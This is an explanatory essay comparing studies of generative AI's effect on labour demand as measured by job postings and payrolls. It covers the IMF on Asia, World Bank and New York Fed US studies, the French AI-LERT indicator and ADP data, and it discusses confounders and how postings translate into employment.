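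The way researchers identify these firms can itself create a link between AI and hiring. If each posting has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning an AI skill, a firm with 10 postings has about a 10 per cent chance of mentioning one at least once, and a firm with 100 has a 63 per cent chance. So a firm that hires rapidly will often end up in the AI group simply because it has posted more advertisements. Economists can avoid this by grouping firms according to their postings in an early year, such as 2023, and measuring only later growth. Lee doesn't say whether the IMF economists did so.

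A better test would compare similar firms before and after they first asked for AI skills. If their hiring was already growing faster, AI is unlikely to be the reason. Results for whole labour markets are less encouraging than those for individual firms. Jaumotte and colleagues linked the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed occupations with low complementarity. Both results can be true if firms that use AI grow by taking customers from firms that don't.

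### Workers who stay put

The IMF economists also saw no movement of workers from exposed occupations towards less exposed ones. About 5 per cent of workers change occupation in a year. These findings must come from data on workers, since a job advertisement doesn't record what the successful applicant did before.

A small increase in workers moving from exposed to less exposed occupations would be hard to detect at this stage. In a survey of 50,000 workers, 2,500 would change occupation in a year. If 500 of them normally made that move, a 10% rise would add 50. But the difference between two yearly counts of that size varies by about 32 from chance alone (√(500 + 550)), so a rise of 50 would not stand out. The finding therefore rules out a large exodus but provides little evidence about a small one.

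Employers have advertised fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, while the people already in those occupations have mostly stayed. Lee argues that the decline therefore hurts people trying to enter these occupations, such as graduates looking for a first job. This is plausible, but the IMF's reported results do not separate junior from senior postings, so they cannot confirm it.

### The "slow-moving tsunami"

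Georgieva sounded much more alarmed than her economists. On 12 October, the day of Kirti's talk, she called AI's effect "a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). She warned that AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital. Liu reports that Georgieva's figure of 40 per cent of jobs worldwide includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates.

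Four days later she told a panel in the same city that "the net impact is positive", but she was concerned about the kind of work that would be left. In remarks that Kurtenbach quotes, she said that service jobs "don't pay a lot" and that young people who would once have gone into routine professional work might end up serving coffee. *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026) quotes a similar remark about graduates working as baristas.

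The Asian postings don't test this forecast, but if it came true, the measured relative decline would be larger, because cafés hiring more baristas would post more advertisements for a less exposed occupation. The gap stayed constant at 10 per cent up to April 2026, so there is no sign that such a shift was accelerating.

Her warning of a tsunami is compatible with the plateau in new advertisements, because the warning is about what may happen to jobs over many years. The IMF economists expect the effects to build up slowly, since postings cover only new recruitment and most people already have a job. If hiring stays 10 per cent lower, it can keep changing who works in an occupation long after the gap has stopped widening.

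The economists also set out three possible futures, according to Lee. In the slowest, practical obstacles keep holding AI back. In a faster one, the effects on jobs arrive all at once in the next recession. Lee considers this the most realistic, arguing that companies try out AI when business is good and use what they have learned to decide on staff numbers when it turns bad. The plateau is weak evidence against this, because the region's economy was still growing by nearly 5 per cent a year when the data ended. The third future is more disruptive, and the economists said it raises questions about competition policy, taxing the gains from AI, workers' rights over the know-how that AI systems absorb from them, and whether countries need their own AI systems.

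## Why other posting studies reach different answers

Two groups of economists have studied US job postings from the same supplier, Lightcast, over almost the same years, and they disagree about AI's effect. At the World Bank, Liu and colleagues found that postings for the occupations most vulnerable to AI had fallen well behind those for other occupations since ChatGPT's release, and that the gap was growing. At the New York Fed, Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa found little sign of a distinct AI effect in their Liberty Street Economics post. The two teams used largely the same postings, so most of the disagreement probably comes from how they sorted and compared them.

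### Two ways to rank the same occupations

Liu and colleagues at the World Bank gave each occupation two scores, one for exposure to AI and one for how likely employers are to replace its workers with AI. They argue that exposure alone doesn't predict demand for workers, because it combines work that AI would automate with work that it would assist. They therefore compared occupations with similar exposure but different replacement scores.

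The substitution score seems to come from IMF research. *Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Yu and Wang, 2025) lists the ILO's exposure scores and the complementarity scores of Pizzinelli and colleagues among its data. Six of the package's output files have abbreviated names that match the groups of features used to calculate complementarity, such as communication, responsibility and routine. An occupation with a high substitution score therefore probably has low complementarity.

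The relative decline averaged 12 per cent but was larger for entry-level jobs, at 18 per cent where employers required no advanced degree and 20 per cent where they required little experience. The largest declines were in administrative support (40 per cent) and professional services (30 per cent). These are probably industries, since the package contains estimates by industry. In the US industry classification, administrative support includes temporary staffing agencies, which place many clerks, so a general drop in demand for temporary office staff could account for part of the 40 per cent.

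The study is unusually easy to inspect because the World Bank has published the code and output, and its analysts checked that the code reproduces the results. Liu and colleagues repeated the event study with other exposure indices, without weights and without controls, and ran placebo tests. One published file appears to compare Lightcast's postings with the official US vacancy survey. Anyone who wants to rerun the code must buy the postings from Lightcast and ask the IMF economists for the complementarity data.

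Audoly and his co-authors ranked occupations by a score from Anthropic. A task scores higher if AI could mostly complete it, if it appears in a sample of real use of Anthropic's models, and if people use AI to automate it rather than to help with it. The occupation's score, from 0 to 1, accounts for how much time workers spend on each task. By this measure, AI has not reached much of the labour market. About 40 per cent of US workers are in occupations that score zero, and fewer than 10 per cent are in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

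Audoly and his co-authors also compared junior with senior postings within the exposed occupations and found no clear trend. Because postings in exposed occupations began to decline relative to others before ChatGPT's release, they conclude that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but is not the main cause.

The two results on junior staff are hard to reconcile. If entry-level postings in vulnerable occupations fell by 18 to 20 per cent and all postings fell by 12 per cent, senior postings must have fallen by less. The results may differ because the World Bank team compared entry-level jobs across occupations, while the New York Fed team compared juniors with seniors in the same occupations. If entry-level hiring weakened most in occupations where nearly all jobs are entry-level, such as data entry, the World Bank comparison would show it but the New York Fed comparison would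 not.

### Following firms instead of occupations

A third study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), examines what happens inside a company after it starts using AI. It draws on 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Companies count as adopters if their job advertisements involve the use of generative AI, and the study compares adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. It presumably focuses on affiliates because their hiring shouldn't influence the company's decision to adopt AI. For example, a German manufacturer is unlikely to adopt AI because of staffing conditions at its Polish subsidiary.

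After adoption, the junior share of the affiliates' workforce fell, mainly because they employed more senior staff. If an affiliate with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds 10 seniors, the junior share drops from 40 to about 36 per cent, even though no junior has lost a job. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found suggestive evidence that total employment at the affiliates grew modestly. Senior employment moved towards AI-exposed occupations, while junior employment may have moved away from them.

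Another US study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified adopters in a similar way, through postings for people who would integrate generative AI into the business, but its results were gloomier. It followed 62 million workers through their résumés and found that junior employment fell sharply after adoption. The results may differ because adoption has different effects at a US headquarters and a foreign affiliate, or because the US firms that adopted AI were already about to cut junior hiring.

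Chandar and Klein Teeselink used a model that splits the change in a firm's demand for each type of worker into two parts. In simplified form:

change in demand for a type of worker = firm-wide productivity effect + change in that type's tasks

The first part, the productivity effect, is the same for everyone at the firm. If AI makes the firm more productive and it wins more business, it needs more staff of every kind. The second part, the task effect, differs between types of staff, because AI takes over some people's tasks and adds to others'. Suppose the productivity effect at a bank is +6 per cent, and the task effect is −8 per cent for clerks and zero for client managers. The bank's demand for clerks then falls by 2 per cent and its demand for client managers rises by 6 per cent.

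A comparison between occupations would show a gap of about 8 per cent, because subtracting one group from the other cancels the productivity effect. The bank's demand for clerks has actually fallen by only about 2 per cent. The IMF economists' figure for Asia and the World Bank team's for the United States both compare occupations, so neither contradicts the finding that adopters grew. In an earlier US study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that demand fell in exposed occupations, but productivity gains at firms that adopted AI offset most of the loss. Their data mostly concern AI from before the chatbots, so the offset may be smaller or larger now.

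### The French vacancy indicator

The November 2026 report that Gibson describes comes from Coface, a French credit insurer, and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, a research group that the economist Axelle Arquié co-founded. Their indicator, AI-LERT, uses vacancies that employers register with France Travail, the French public employment service. It compares occupations within the same sector and measures changes from the third quarter of 2022.

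Enough of the method behind *The Next Automation Frontier* is public to compare it with those of the other studies. The paper, by Arquié, Duthoit and Subileau, sets out the exposure estimates, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the team broke 923 occupations into elementary tasks. According to Coface, the scores follow explicit rules and measure technical exposure rather than net job losses.

By the third quarter of 2026, an extra 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4 per cent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8 and 10.2 per cent. In France there was no significant relationship before the release. The gap appeared in the third quarter of 2023 and has widened since.

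These figures are slopes, so they aren't directly comparable with a gap between two groups. If the French figure means 12.4 per cent fewer vacancies for every 10 points of exposure, two groups 8 points apart would show a gap of about 10 per cent, like the one in Asia. Groups 15 points apart would show a gap of about 18 per cent (0.876^1.5 ≈ 0.82).

The decline affected experienced staff as well as beginners. It was 14 per cent for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16 per cent for those requiring more than four years, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Oddly, the decline at every level of experience exceeds the overall 12.4 per cent, probably because the sample or the weights differ between the two calculations.

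Coface and the observatory say that their results don't isolate AI's contribution. These data could also show fewer vacancies for office staff without any fall in demand, if French employers have been moving those postings from the public service to private job sites.

### The designs compared

| Study | Data and period | How it measures AI | Comparison | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
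| IMF on Asia, as told by Lee | About 40 million postings, 19 economies, monthly to April 2026 | IMF exposure index from 2023 | More and less exposed occupations | Country, industry and month; remote work | Relative decline of nearly 10%, then flat |
| IMF global study | Reportedly 700 million postings, 110 economies; period unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Reportedly more and less exposed occupations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
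| Liu and colleagues | 285 million US postings, 2018 to mid-2025 | Substitution score | Occupations above and below the median | AI exposure; several fixed effects | Relative decline of 12% on average, growing from 6% to 18% |
| Liberty Street Economics | US postings, 2018 to 2025 | Anthropic score, partly from observed use | Occupations scoring at least 0.2 and all others | Occupation; economy-wide changes | Relative decline that began before 2022, flat after 2023 |
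| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | 1.25 billion postings and 154 million employment records, 41 countries | Adoption, inferred from advertisements | Foreign affiliates of adopters and of other companies | Comparable affiliates; an instrument for adoption | Lower junior share, mainly through senior growth |
| Coface and the observatory, as told by Gibson | Vacancies at France Travail, to the third quarter of 2026 | Tasks that AI could automate | More and less exposed occupations | Sector | 12.4% lower growth per 10 points of exposure, still widening |

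### What could explain the disagreement

Any explanation of why the two US results differ is an inference, because Liu and colleagues published first and the New York Fed team did not rerun Liu and colleagues' comparison.

The comparison group is the likeliest source. The table below uses invented numbers of postings for three occupations.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks (exposed, easy to replace) | 1,000 | 800 |
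| Lawyers (exposed, hard to replace) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cooks (hardly exposed) | 1,000 | 920 |

The World Bank team's method would compare clerks with lawyers and find a relative decline of 20 per cent. A comparison by exposure alone would group clerks with lawyers, whose combined postings fell from 2,000 to 1,800, and compare them with cooks. The relative decline would then be about 2 per cent (0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.98). The methods differ less in the real studies, because Anthropic's score also gives more weight to automation. But the score still leaves many occupations whose tasks people rarely bring to a chatbot in the comparison group, including any whose postings fell for reasons unrelated to AI.

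Anthropic's score probably also gives programmers more weight, since they use its models heavily. Programmers' postings boomed in 2021 and were falling before ChatGPT was released, which could explain why the New York Fed team found an early decline and the World Bank team apparently did not. Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in posting trends, presumably in the years before the release. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) recommends using several exposure measures because other researchers have found the scores unstable.

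The controls differ too. The New York Fed team's controls don't remove the effect of a slump limited to the technology industry, whereas the World Bank team could compare occupations more narrowly. An online summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues, written with help from a language model, describes their data as 6.8 million combinations of state, industry, occupation and quarter. Economists could check whether the controls explain the different results by adding industry-by-quarter fixed effects to the New York Fed regression. If the early decline disappeared and a later one remained, the two US studies would largely agree.

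The studies' end dates do not explain why the gap is still growing in only some of them. It was widening in the World Bank data, which end in mid-2025, and in the French data, which end in the third quarter of 2026. It was flat in the New York Fed data to 2025 and in the Asian data to April 2026. A late surge in AI's abilities can't produce that pattern by itself, though differences in adoption between countries might explain some of it.

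Some studies use a different outcome. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, tracks each occupation's share of online advertisements. Software developers, sales and marketing professionals and database specialists have lost share in most member states since late 2022, while construction trades, mechanics and transport workers have gained. Shares are less sensitive than counts to changes in the number of websites a supplier tracks. But shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so a boom in one group lowers everyone else's share. If exposed occupations have 400 of 1,000 postings, their share drops from 40 to 37.5 per cent whether they lose 40 postings or lose none while the other 600 grow to 667.

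Fixed occupation scores can also miss changes within a job. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used language models to score the exposure of each US posting from its text. Under this measure, a firm can reduce its exposure by hiring for other occupations or by rewriting the duties of the same ones. They found that senior jobs adjusted earlier and mainly through hiring for other occupations, while junior jobs adjusted through a broader mix. The IMF's count for Asia would include shifts between occupations but miss most changes in duties.

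### Higher interest rates

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and took them from near zero to above 5 per cent by the middle of 2023. Hiring a programmer to build a new product is an investment, because the employer pays now and earns the money back later. When borrowing is expensive, employers can postpone such hiring more easily than hiring a cashier. Many of the jobs that employers can easily delay filling are also highly exposed to AI.

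If interest rates caused the relative decline, it should have begun in 2022 and been larger where rates rose more. It should also shrink as rates fall. Rates almost certainly affected hiring as a whole. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a LinkedIn report that puts global hiring nearly 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, largely because of economic uncertainty and monetary policy. Liu and Webber also conclude that AI did not drive the overall US slowdown, "even modestly". But a slowdown that affects all occupations equally creates no gap between them. Country-industry-month fixed effects remove only the part of the slowdown that occupations share, so they don't rule out interest rates as a cause of the gap.

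Economists with data from many countries can use differences in monetary policy to separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI. Suppose exposed postings fall by 14 per cent relative to others in a country that raised rates by 5 points, and by 6 per cent in a country that left them unchanged. If the countries are otherwise alike, higher rates account for a fall of about 8.5 per cent in the first country (0.86 / 0.94 ≈ 0.915), and AI and anything else the two share account for the other 6 per cent. In a regression, this means adding the exposure score multiplied by each country's interest rate. Japan and China would be good places to try this, because Japan kept its policy rate below zero until March 2024 and China was cutting rates while most other countries raised them. If exposed postings showed a relative decline of the usual size in both, that would be strong evidence against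 interest rates as the main cause.

Within one country, researchers can control for the state of the job market. Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used US data on workers and vacancies and controlled for labour market tightness, which compares vacancies with job seekers, as well as industry and time effects. They found that since late 2022, the chance of finding a job has fallen more for workers in occupations and industries with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. But they also say employers may be holding back because of economic uncertainty, and they see recent signs of recovery for these workers. A recovery would be easier to explain if the business cycle caused part of the decline.

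Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't avoids much of the problem, since interest rates rise for both. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studied firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. To separate the effect of adoption from other reasons for cutting staff, it used an instrument based on how firms buy software, which affects whether a firm adopts Copilot but should not otherwise affect its hiring. Technical hiring and postings fell after adoption, while separations did not rise. Postings stayed up for as long as before, so faster hiring doesn't seem to explain the drop in postings.

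The study also checked whether budget cycles or general hiring freezes could explain the result. Scheduled contract reviews had no effect on hiring by themselves, which makes it less likely that firms were cutting all their costs when they bought the tool. This is better evidence of an AI effect than any comparison between occupations can provide, but it covers only technical jobs at firms that buy one kind of tool.

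### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, when people were working, shopping and entertaining themselves online, and began to cut back in 2022. If the relative decline in exposed postings is a return to normal after that boom, those postings should have risen above their usual level before they fell, and stopped falling at roughly that level. Postings should also have fallen most in the occupations where they had risen most.

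A long series is the simplest way to test whether a result depends on the starting date. Suppose an index of programmers' postings relative to those for other occupations is 100 in 2019, 130 in early 2022, 120 in the third quarter of 2022 and 105 in 2025. The index has fallen by 12.5 per cent since the quarter before ChatGPT's release but risen by 5 per cent since 2019. A study whose data begin in 2021 could not show the rise since 2019.

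The New York Fed results fit this explanation well because the decline started early and then stopped. The Asian results fit it less well if the two groups moved together before November 2022, because exposed occupations would then have had no boom relative to others to reverse. The IMF economists could settle much of this by publishing their estimates for each month back to 2019, if the data go back that far.

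Researchers can also leave out the technology industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did so in their payroll study of young workers, and their results held. Or researchers can look at exposed occupations that were not in especially high demand in 2021, such as bookkeepers and insurance clerks, because the end of a boom would not explain a fall in their postings. The French indicator shows vacancies 20 to 35 per cent below expected levels in accounting, law and human resources as well as in IT, which suggests that the decline in France is not just the aftermath of a technology boom. Human resources may be an exception, because companies that stop hiring need fewer recruiters.

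The fixed effects remove a slump shared by the whole technology industry, but they don't remove a slump in programming jobs at banks, retailers and hospitals, which also competed for programmers in 2021. Controlling for the size of each occupation's boom, such as its growth in postings from 2019 to early 2022, would allow for a faster decline in the occupations that grew most. But if the occupations that boomed are also those where AI is most useful, this control would also remove some of AI's effect from the estimate.

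### Remote work

Employers advertised many more remote jobs after 2020, and some later called their staff back to the office. Both changes could lower postings for office occupations. A remote job attracts applicants from a wide area, so the employer may fill it without advertising again. An employer that ends remote work may stop posting the same job in several cities.

If remote work explains the relative decline, postings should have fallen for jobs that people can do from home, whatever their AI exposure. The invented figures below illustrate this pattern.

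| Change in postings | More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can work from home | −12% | −11% |
| People must be on site | −1% | 0% |

AI exposure makes almost no difference within either row. But most exposed jobs are in the first row and most others are in the second, so a simple comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations would show a large gap. If AI were the cause, the fall would appear throughout the first column, including among on-site workers such as bank tellers and receptionists.

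Country-industry-month fixed effects don't account for remote work, so the IMF economists needed a separate control for remote work in Asia. Brynjolfsson and colleagues went further and excluded occupations that people can do from home, which did not change their main findings.

The IMF economists' control for remote work may not work equally well in all 19 economies. Employers in Singapore or Australia probably changed their remote work policies much more than employers in Cambodia. If the regression allows only one effect of remote work per month for all countries, it will correct too little in some and too much in others. Letting the effect vary by country would solve this, but the estimates would become very imprecise because some countries have few occupations.

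Controlling for whether a job can be done from home may also remove part of the effect economists want to measure. People can do a job from home largely because they do it on a screen, which also makes the job accessible to an AI agent. An estimate of 10 per cent after the control could therefore understate AI's effect, so a study should report the result with and without the control.

### Offshoring

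A company that has learned to manage programmers working from home may decide to hire programmers in Bangalore instead. Postings for occupations exposed to AI would then fall in rich countries and rise in the countries that receive the work. A study that uses only US data could easily mistake the fall for an effect of AI.

Pooling more countries doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose companies move 100 programming vacancies from Singapore to India. Programming postings fall from 1,000 to 900 in Singapore, or 10 per cent, and rise from 5,000 to 5,100 in India, or 2 per cent. A study that gives the two countries equal weight would report an average fall of 4 per cent, even though the total is still 6,000. The fixed effects don't correct for this, because the move changes the balance between programmers and other staff within the same country, industry and month.

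*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* tested for offshoring directly by comparing the same firms' hiring in their home countries and in India, their main offshore engineering hub. It found no evidence that firms shifted hiring to India after adopting Copilot. If anything, hiring slowed more in India than in the home countries, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Offshoring could still have reduced hiring at firms that don't use Copilot.

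Offshoring from the West is unlikely to have caused the decline in Asia, because India and the Philippines are among the main destinations. More work arriving from American and European companies would raise postings for programmers and call-centre staff there, making the relative decline look smaller. Moves within the region, such as from Singapore to India, could still bias the average in the other direction. The IMF economists could check by reporting separate results for countries that send work abroad and countries that receive it. A fall in both groups would be evidence against offshoring, while a fall in the sending countries and a matching rise in the receiving ones would suggest that much of the work had only moved.

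## What a fall in postings says about employment

If employers post 10 per cent fewer advertisements for bookkeepers, the number of bookkeepers in work could fall by much less than 10 per cent, or not at all. One posting may lead to several hires or none, many hires happen without a posting, and employment also depends on how many people leave. For one occupation over one year:

hires = postings × positions per posting × share of positions filled + hires without a posting

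Suppose employers post 100 advertisements for an average of 1.5 positions each and fill 80 per cent of the positions. They make 120 hires this way and another 80 through acquaintances or direct approaches, for a total of 200. If postings fall to 90 and nothing else changes, total hires fall by 6 per cent, to 188. If the number of positions per posting, the share filled or the number of hires made without advertisements also changes, postings and hires may move by quite different amounts.

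### Advertisements that lead to no hire

AI tools make job advertisements easier to write, which may have increased the number that don't lead to a hire. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) tested this on an online labour market by offering randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft. These employers were 19 per cent more likely to post a job and spent 44 per cent less time writing, but the number of matches with workers did not increase. Hires per posting must therefore have fallen by about 16 per cent (1 / 1.19 ≈ 0.84). The extra postings came from employers who were less intent on hiring. An earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), has similar figures, with employers 20 per cent more likely to post and 18 per cent less likely to hire.

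Extra advertisements don't bias a comparison between occupations if they are equally common in both groups. But firms that recruit programmers may well have started using AI drafts sooner than restaurants did. If hires in exposed occupations fell by 15 per cent relative to others, but AI drafts added 6 per cent to their postings, the postings would show a relative decline of only 10 per cent (0.85 × 1.06 ≈ 0.90). AI drafts probably increase postings less in practice than in the experiment, because a company that needs a budget for a permanent position before advertising it won't post on a whim.

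Researchers may also find it harder to filter out advertisements from employers who aren't serious about hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that before AI, employers who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one, and applicants took length as a sign that the employer was serious. The AI drafts, however, were all about the same length.

### Other gaps between postings and hires

Large employers often recruit many people with one advertisement. A call centre, for example, might post one advertisement whether it needs 20 people or 10. Counts of postings can therefore miss cuts to graduate schemes, which are among the main ways into some occupations exposed to AI.

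Employers also fill jobs from within. A bank that trains a clerk to become a client manager changes employment in two occupations without advertising for either. Jaumotte and colleagues warn that vacancy data may understate the demand for new skills in countries where firms keep staff for a long time and train them. They also found that companies that buy other firms to gain their staff then slow outside hiring for new skills, so the buyer's postings fall just after its workforce has grown.

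A shift towards unadvertised hiring would look like a fall in demand. If employers in the first example filled 12 of the 120 advertised jobs through referrals instead, they would post 10 per cent fewer jobs and still hire 200 people.

The number of live postings can also fall because employers choose candidates faster and take advertisements down sooner. The study of firms that adopted GitHub Copilot could rule this out because it also measured hires and how long postings stayed up, but few posting studies can.

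### Official surveys of vacancies and hiring

Statistical offices avoid several of these problems by asking employers directly. In the main US survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a sample of employers report each month how many positions were open on the last business day and how many people they hired and lost during the month. They report quits and layoffs separately. A position counts as open only if the employer is recruiting outside the firm and the work could start within 30 days.

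Under these rules, a call centre looking for 20 people reports 20 openings. Someone who gets a job through a friend counts as a hire, and an old advertisement with no job behind it doesn't count as an opening. But the results are by industry, not occupation.

Economists can still use the survey to check postings for a whole industry. The invented cases below show how the three measures might differ.

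| Postings | Surveyed openings | Surveyed hires | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | −10% | −10% | Employers need fewer new workers |
| −10% | 0% | 0% | Employers advertise elsewhere, or the supplier has lost some websites |
| −10% | −10% | 0% | Employers fill positions faster |
| 0% | −10% | −10% | More advertisements have no job behind them |

Even in the first case, total employment may not have fallen, because employers also need fewer new workers when fewer existing ones leave.

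### From hires to employment

Take an occupation with 1,000 workers, of whom 20 per cent leave each year. Employers hire 200 people a year, so employment is steady. Postings then fall by 10 per cent and stay there. If hires fall in proportion, employers take on 180 people a year:

| Year | Workers at the start | Leave | Hired | Workers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 980 |
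| 2 | 980 | 196 | 180 | 964 |
| 3 | 964 | 193 | 180 | 951 |

Employment falls from 1,000 towards 900, the level at which the 20 per cent who leave each year equal the 180 who arrive. After t years it is 900 + 100 × 0.8^t, so about half the loss happens in the first three years.

Employment therefore keeps falling long after hiring has stopped falling. The IMF economists found that the postings gap in Asia stayed at 10 per cent, but the employment gap could still widen every year.

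How quickly employment falls after a drop in hiring depends on turnover. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and hiring falls by 10 per cent. If 40 per cent of workers leave each year, annual hires fall from 400 to 360 and employment is about 922 after three years. If only 10 per cent leave, hires fall from 100 to 90 and employment is about 973 after three years. Employment eventually falls to 900 in both cases, but the loss would show up much sooner in a call centre, where turnover is high, than among actuaries.

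If separations also fall to 180 a year, employment stays at 1,000. This could easily happen, because people are less likely to quit when there are fewer jobs to move to. In US payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates had fallen since 2022, in all age groups and at all levels of AI exposure.

Postings can also fall because fewer workers quit. Employers post many jobs to replace people who have left, so if 20 fewer people quit, employers need 20 fewer replacements. Postings then fall by 10 per cent, although no employer has cut a job. A researcher with only the postings could not distinguish this from a firm that replaces leavers with software.

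The assumption that hires fall in proportion to postings is also doubtful. In the first example, a 10 per cent fall in postings reduced hires to 188, so employment would approach 940 instead of 900. The Asian figure is a decline relative to less exposed occupations. If postings for those occupations had grown by 10 per cent, postings for exposed occupations would have fallen by only 1 per cent (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). Hires would be 198 a year, and employment would approach 990.

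### Why new entrants suffer first

A fall in job postings affects graduates, who need to be hired to start a career, more than experienced workers who already have jobs. An employed bookkeeper, for example, loses little unless she wants to change jobs.

Suppose people enter an occupation at 22 and leave it 40 years later. With 25 entrants a year, it has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 are aged 22 to 25. Entry then falls by 10 per cent, to an average of 22.5 a year. After four years, everyone aged 22 to 25 has entered at the lower rate, so that group has shrunk by 10 per cent, to 90. Total employment has fallen by 1 per cent, to 990. The whole loss is in the youngest group because everyone hired is 22, not because employers prefer experienced staff.

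Any hiring slowdown can reduce young people's employment, so a fall in it is weak evidence that AI is replacing junior work in particular. *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, 2026) examines how young people's job prospects in the euro area have recently worsened during such a slowdown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern was no longer significant after controlling for how many workers in the occupation had degrees.

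The French vacancies Gibson describes fell for experienced staff as well as beginners. This may not contradict the payroll results, because most experienced workers already have jobs. Employers can advertise for fewer of them without much changing how many are employed, at least for a few years.

### Layoffs, hours, unemployment and pay

Job postings don't record layoffs. A company that dismisses 50 people and stops hiring looks the same in a count of postings as one that stops hiring but keeps all its staff. Measuring layoffs requires records of job separations or unemployment benefit claims. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Hyman and colleagues used such claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

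Postings also don't measure the hours people work. If a firm cuts its clerks' week from 40 hours to 35, it reduces their work by an eighth, but its postings and headcount can stay the same.

Unemployment depends on what people do when they aren't hired for a job. If employers hire 20 fewer graduates as analysts, some of those graduates may take jobs in shops, return to university or stop looking for work, and the usual statistics don't count them as unemployed.

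Many postings list pay, but only the pay offered to new staff, which may move differently from the pay of people already in the job. Jaumotte and colleagues found that advertised pay was about 7.5 to 8 per cent higher in British postings that listed new AI skills than in similar postings. In the United States, the premium was above 8 per cent for skills in building AI and close to 2 per cent for skills in using it. In the payroll data, real base pay for workers who stayed at the same firm grew more slowly in exposed jobs than in other jobs, while starting pay for older new hires grew slightly faster in exposed jobs.

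### What US payrolls show

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has the most detailed US evidence on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the scores of Eloundou and her co-authors.

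They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

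The 16 per cent in an earlier version adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so the 19 per cent is not an update of it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, explain that the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to modelling choices after improvements to the data. Those estimates still point in the same direction, but the evidence that the gap exists within firms is weaker than it was a year ago.

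Unlike postings, the payroll records show separately how many people join and leave. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations, so the gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals. In the simple occupation above, where people enter at 22, entry would have to fall by about 21 per cent at the start to produce a 19 per cent shortfall after about three and a half years. That is close to the relative fall of 18 to 20 per cent that the World Bank team found in entry-level US postings. The match is only suggestive, since the two teams used different exposure measures and real workers don't all start at 22.

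The evidence is weakest on the role of education. In a longer sample that starts in 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, which is not statistically significant. The data don't settle whether the education control removes part of AI's effect, because AI is best at the kind of work people learn to do at university, or removes a bias, because the pandemic harmed students' education and employers now find graduates less well prepared.

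ADP's clients may also not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. Recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. The gap therefore looks reliable for private office work, but it would be wrong to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole country.

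An earlier boom can explain only part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They had lost the first 13 by November 2022, which returned them to their pre-pandemic position, and they lost the other 17 afterwards.

Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 per cent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, and 1.1 per cent higher in the least exposed. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in all occupations, it was 1.3 per cent lower.

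### Unemployment among recent graduates

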